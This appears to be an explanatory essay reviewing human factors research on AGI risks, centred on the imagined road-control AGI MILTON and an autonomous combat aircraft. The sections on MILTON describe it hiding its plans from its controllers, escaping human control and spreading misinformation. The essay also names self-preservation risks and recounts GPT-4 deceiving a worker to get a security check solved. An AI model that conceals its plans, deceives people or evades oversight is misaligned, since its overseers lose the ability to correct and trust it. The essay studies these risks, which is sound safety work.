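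This is a reasonable argument for publishing more research in journals, but a less convincing one for excluding everything else from a review of AGI's risks, because a serious risk is just as serious when described in a preprint. Peer review was also the only filter for quality. The researchers did not record how good each paper's evidence or reasoning was, so a short essay and a formal model count equally in the results.

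The review describes the outcomes that authors in one part of the literature were worried about up to August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Its main limitation is that it does not show how likely any of those outcomes are, or whether the proposed controls would prevent them.

### The MIT repository and a survey of experts

The review has nonetheless become a standard reference. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) presents a public database of AI risks built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By 2026 the database held 1,725 risks from 74 documents, including McLean's review. The team also used the review as one of four key papers to check whether its search was working. By November 2025 the review had 199 citations on Google Scholar, the tenth-highest number among the documents for which the team could get a count. Citations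 measure attention, and a review with a clear title will attract them when the subject has few reviews.

Only 25 of the repository's 74 documents are peer-reviewed journal articles. The rest are preprints, conference papers and reports, so a journals-only rule like McLean's would have excluded about two-thirds of the collection. The repository covers AI in general, and the proportion could be different for AGI alone.

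Slattery and colleagues dealt with the mixture of causes and results by classifying each risk twice, once by how it arises and once by the harm it does. The first classification records whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system goes into use. The coders could not assign a clear intention to any of the risks from McLean's review, because categories as broad as "unsafe goals" could describe either sabotage or a mistake. Like the review, the repository doesn't record how likely or severe the risks are.

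Several of the same researchers then tried to estimate likelihood and severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The method avoids a weakness of McLean's football workshops, which recorded no individual ratings. McLean and Salmon are among the study's 188 authors, but a core team of five designed and analysed it. Many of the other authors, probably including McLean and Salmon, were on the expert panel.

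The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 risks from the repository. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or financial losses above US$100 billion.

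Without new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average estimate was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and fell to 12% with practical safeguards. Two other risks closely match categories in McLean's review. With the same safeguards, the average fell from about 17% to 9% for AI that pursues goals that conflict with human goals, and from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers.

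These figures are averages of opinion and may be too high. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 completed the survey, and those most worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Estimates for 2030 in earlier forecasting tournaments were between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they were for far worse events, in one case with a threshold of 800 million deaths. The low financial threshold makes the new figures hard to interpret, because an expert who expects a very costly cyberattack and one who expects mass deaths could both put their points on "catastrophic".

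The experts gave most of the responsibility for reducing these risks to the developers of general-purpose AI, and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. That fits two of the kinds of control that Salmon, Hancock and Carden proposed in 2019, controls on developers and controls in the surrounding system. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards would work or what they would cost.

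## Forecasting the risks of imagined AGI systems

Few of the papers in McLean's review described what their AGI did, so the group wrote its own detailed descriptions of future systems. These descriptions, called envisioned worlds, let researchers analyse a system's risks before anyone builds it. Planners in business and space travel use the same approach.

The group imagined two systems. In his statement for the Future of Life Institute, Salmon identifies them as MILTON, an AGI that manages road transport, and The Executor, an uncrewed combat aircraft system. McLean led the main study of MILTON, and Salmon led the work on The Executor.

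### Building MILTON

In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2023), McLean, King and colleagues imagined an Australian state government putting an AGI in charge of its roads around 2050. The AGI is called MILTON, short for Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network. Its goals would be safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and economic performance. It would control driverless cars, electronic signs and surveillance systems, but people would still drive some vehicles. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists would monitor it.

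The researchers developed this world in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which present-day functions an AGI could take over. In the other two, they built a Work Domain Analysis, the method McLean had used on football, working down from MILTON's goals to the functions and physical objects that would serve them. They also drew on a model that Read, McLean and others had published of who controls what in Australia's current road system.

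A Work Domain Analysis shows what a system needs, but not who has to give what information to whom. To show this, six of the eight authors spent two days drawing EAST's three networks. The other two, Neville Stanton and Chris Baber, reviewed the networks, and the team revised them until everyone agreed.

- The task network has five tasks: operating the roads, monitoring the roads, operating the AGI, managing the AGI, and managing public relations. Five tasks allow 5 × 4 = 20 links, and the team drew 15, which gives a density of 0.75. People monitor only the management of the AGI.
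- The agent network, which EAST users call the social network, has 33 people, organisations and technologies. They include MILTON, the police, cyclists, insurers and phone apps.
- The information network has 41 kinds of information, such as traffic status, crash data and MILTON's plans.

The researchers then combined the networks by listing the information that should pass along each link between tasks or agents.

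### Breaking one link

EAST Broken Links turns this description into a risk assessment. Stanton and Harvey (2016) introduced it in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, using a military example of a Hawk aircraft and a frigate. They found that reducing the risks to the Hawk increased the risks to the frigate, which an analyst looking only at the aircraft would have missed.

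One of MILTON's links runs to its human controllers, and the analysis of that link goes as follows:

1. The combined network lists what MILTON should send its controllers, including its plans, its behaviour and the reasons for its decisions.
2. The analyst supposes that the plans do not arrive.
3. The analyst works out the consequence. The controllers don't know what MILTON intends, so they can't compare it with what they programmed MILTON to do, and they may lose control of it.
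4. The analyst records this as a risk that MILTON will remove itself from human control.

Suppose MILTON plans to push people into driverless cars by timing traffic lights so that trips in human-driven cars take longer. Controllers can stop the plan if they see it. If they don't, they may only notice more complaints about delays, and could take months to find the cause.

McLean and colleagues allow that the plans might fail to arrive either because of a software fault or because MILTON is hiding them. A backup channel would deal with a fault but not with concealment. The researchers call access to MILTON's data, simulations and plans a critical design requirement, but this access would help only if what MILTON showed its controllers was true.

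### The 363 risks

Repeating this procedure gave 141 risks from the task network and 222 from the agent network.

| Category | Task risks | Agent risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| Removal from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
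| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Separate risks | 141 | 222 | 363 |

The category counts add up to 488 because one risk can belong to more than one category. For example, if MILTON lacks information about the status of the vehicles connected to it, it can't manage them safely or efficiently, so the researchers counted that risk under both safety and efficiency.

These totals depend heavily on how the team drew the model. Each risk is roughly one kind of information missing from one link, so splitting "crash/injury data" into two items would have raised the count without making the roads any more dangerous. McLean and colleagues also present public relations as a risk that earlier AGI research had not identified, since a distrustful public might have MILTON removed. But they had made public relations one of the five tasks, and the centrality figures imply that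 7 of the 15 task links start or end there, so the model was bound to produce many public relations risks.

They also describe harm to learning and improvement as a core finding. In their coding, 362 of the 363 risks would hold back improvements to MILTON, the road system or both. Because this category covers almost every risk, it can't help anyone decide which risks to deal with first.

The count also doesn't measure likelihood or severity. A bus company not receiving its cost data counts as one risk, and so does a control team not receiving MILTON's plans. Only 21 risks concern removal from human control, but any one of them could matter more than all 132 efficiency risks combined. Analysts would need a further step to rank the risks, such as estimating the probability and harm of each, but those estimates would be guesses because the AGI does not exist.

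Some of the most striking dangers in the paper come from what MILTON might do with information even when the links between agents are working. The researchers noticed that social media and personal apps were among the best-connected agents, and that MILTON would probably have to use them to influence cyclists and pedestrians. They reasoned that it might spread misinformation, lobby governments or persuade insurers to raise premiums to get human drivers off the road. They even suggested that a more advanced MILTON might recommend abolishing the road system, because it kills people, costs too much and pollutes.

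### An inconsistency in the agent network

The description of the agent network does not match its reported size. McLean and colleagues write that they included only links between MILTON and other agents. With 32 other agents and two directions, there could be at most 64 such links. Yet they report 546 links and a density of 0.51. These figures fit a network in which any of the 33 agents can link to any other, which allows 33 × 32 = 1,056 links.

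Most likely, they drew the whole network and calculated its statistics, but broke only MILTON's own links. The centrality figures support this. Personal apps have outgoing links to about 27 of the other 32 agents, which would be impossible if every link involved MILTON. By the same figures, MILTON has about 31 links of its own, so the 222 agent risks would average roughly seven per link.

On this reading, the risk count is still valid as a count of failures in MILTON's own communications, but it leaves out most of the network. The analysis does not include, for example, a driverless car failing to warn a cyclist or the police failing to tell an ambulance crew about a blocked road. McLean and colleagues acknowledge this and say they present only a subset of the potential risks.

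### Validation and rival methods

McLean broke the links himself, and Salmon and the other authors reviewed the results. Brandon King sorted the risks into categories, and McLean checked them. Nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks.

The paper defends this on three grounds. The team included people who had developed EAST and the broken-links method, its members had long experience of road safety research, and no AGI for managing roads was under development, so there were no experts to consult. There were indeed no experts on a complete MILTON, but traffic engineers, police officers and insurers could have said what information they need now and what goes wrong without it. For the football model, McLean had taken a draft to eight experts from outside the research team. A similar workshop on MILTON could have tested much of the model, though not whether its AGI was realistic.

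The study also leaves out the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, including cyberattack. McLean and colleagues explain that they were studying what happens when information does not arrive, not how it travels. Because the method works by breaking links, it misses false information that does arrive, such as false traffic data that a hacker feeds to MILTON or a convincing but false plan that an AGI sends its controllers. It also breaks links one at a time, so it misses combinations of failures, which Stanton and Harvey had recommended studying in future research. The Mangatepopo drownings, for example, followed several failures on the same day.

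Other methods may do better than EAST Broken Links. McCormack, Read and colleagues, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, compared it with three others on an imaginary system of physical work. Four analysts used one method each, and the researchers compared their results with a benchmark analysis. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) did best overall, with the largest share of the benchmark's risks found and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. STPA examines control actions that someone takes wrongly or at the wrong time, as well as those that never happen, so it could pick up some dangers that a search for missing information would not.

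McCormack and colleagues, who included McLean, had only one analyst for each method, so STPA may simply have had the best analyst. Separate tests of STPA, EAST Broken Links and a third method found weak to moderate reliability and validity for all three. That is a reason to apply more than one method to MILTON, and to have several analysts apply each independently.

### The combat aircraft

The group used two methods on the aircraft, beginning with Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes, which applies the same idea to the items in a Work Domain Analysis instead of the links in a network. In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) reported that the most critical risks came from an AGI that pursued its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or became too intelligent for people to manage, rather than from poor performance.

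Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, added EAST Broken Links and sorted the risks of the aircraft system into five categories:

- sub-optimal performance, in which the system does its job badly
- goal alignment, in which its goals conflict with what people want
- superintelligence, in which it becomes too capable for people to manage
- over-control, in which control goes too far
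- enfeeblement, a term that in AI safety usually means people losing skills and independence as they come to rely on machines

Suppose a commander orders the aircraft to protect a convoy. If it fails to detect a missile launcher, it has performed poorly, and better sensors and more testing might fix the problem. But if it detects everything and destroys every vehicle that could conceivably become a threat, better sensors would not help, because it is already doing its assigned task very effectively.

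Salmon and colleagues conclude that existing defence design processes could manage most of the performance risks, but that conventional safety management has never dealt with goal alignment or superintelligence. For the remaining risks, they call for the group's usual controls on developers, inside the AGI and in the surrounding system. The aircraft study is more useful than the MILTON count for deciding where new research should go, because it separates familiar engineering problems from those without an established remedy. It is still a forecast about an imagined machine, and nobody has yet shown that the proposed controls would work on a real one.

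Real combat aircraft have since moved closer to the group's scenario. In a test in California, an AI-enabled YFQ-44A drone located and targeted a digital threat on its own, then launched a missile under human supervision, according to OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026). Such a drone is not necessarily an AGI, but the test raises the practical question of who can stop it and how quickly.

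### Ten specialists on what to do about AGI

In 2023 McLean, Salmon, Read and seven other human factors specialists published answers to three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which human factors concepts matter most, and how the discipline can help make AGI safe. Each wrote independently, with a guideline of 500 words, and Salmon compiled the answers.

McLean wrote that he had been sceptical about AGI, but that advanced chatbots had persuaded him it might be possible, though "still a long way off". He emphasised the risk that an AGI's goals might conflict. A road AGI that can't satisfy every goal at once might put safety first and cause gridlock, or put traffic flow first and make the roads less safe. He suggested setting minimum and maximum priorities for each goal. For example, MILTON might be allowed to pursue shorter journeys only while deaths stayed below a fixed limit, which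 somebody would have to choose.

The others disagreed about basic matters. Nancy Cooke did not think AGI was possible and wanted researchers to build narrow AI that complements people. Missy Cummings was more concerned that people trusted existing systems too much, as drivers do when they climb into the back seat of a Tesla. Baber argued that aligning an AGI with human values would not solve the problem, because it would require people to express those values as quantities to maximise, which they cannot do. Read feared that a superintelligent AGI might see humans as the cause of the world's problems, or might make life so easy that people lost their sense of purpose.

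There was more agreement about the role of human factors. Several authors wanted specialists in the discipline to work directly with AGI developers, and Catherine Burns urged them to publish in computer science journals as well as their own. Salmon thought that people in AI safety did not fully understand what the discipline could do. Peter Hancock, the most pessimistic, expected commercial pressure and the speed of AI development to leave human factors with little influence.

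McLean also criticised the methods he was using, because most of them give a static picture of a system and take a long time to apply, while an AGI might learn and change quickly. He wanted to combine them with computer simulations that could run many versions of a system. The MILTON analysis, for example, examines one arrangement of links, even though MILTON is expected to keep improving itself. A simulation could let the links and priorities change over time, but its results would still depend on what the modellers assumed about MILTON's behaviour.

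### Arrival dates and evidence in 2026

McLean and colleagues thought AGI was decades away. They cited estimates, based on expert surveys published in 2011 and 2016, that it would arrive between 2040 and 2070, and they set MILTON in 2050 to match.

Some people in the industry now think AGI is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI systems must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The organisation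 behind the benchmark warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI.

McLean defines AGI as at least human-level intelligence across many tasks, but this doesn't settle the dispute either, because the definition includes no threshold for "many" and no way to measure human level. For safety, the label may matter less than what a system can do and what people let it control. A road authority could give a capable model access to traffic signals without anyone agreeing that it was an AGI.

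If AGI arrives well before 2050, some of the assumptions behind MILTON will no longer hold. A state that adopted such a system in 2028 would have far more human-driven cars on its roads than the researchers imagined for 2050, and less time to prepare laws and train controllers. It might also adapt a general-purpose model that already works online instead of commissioning a system just for roads. In that case, one of the first things to assess would be the internet connection, which the study left out.

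Researchers also have better evidence now. The main real example of AI deception in the MILTON paper was an early test of GPT-4, in which the model pretended to be a person with a vision impairment so that a human would solve an online security check for it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has since documented misconduct by a real AI agent in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Analysts can compare records like these with the failures a method predicted to see which kinds it missed.
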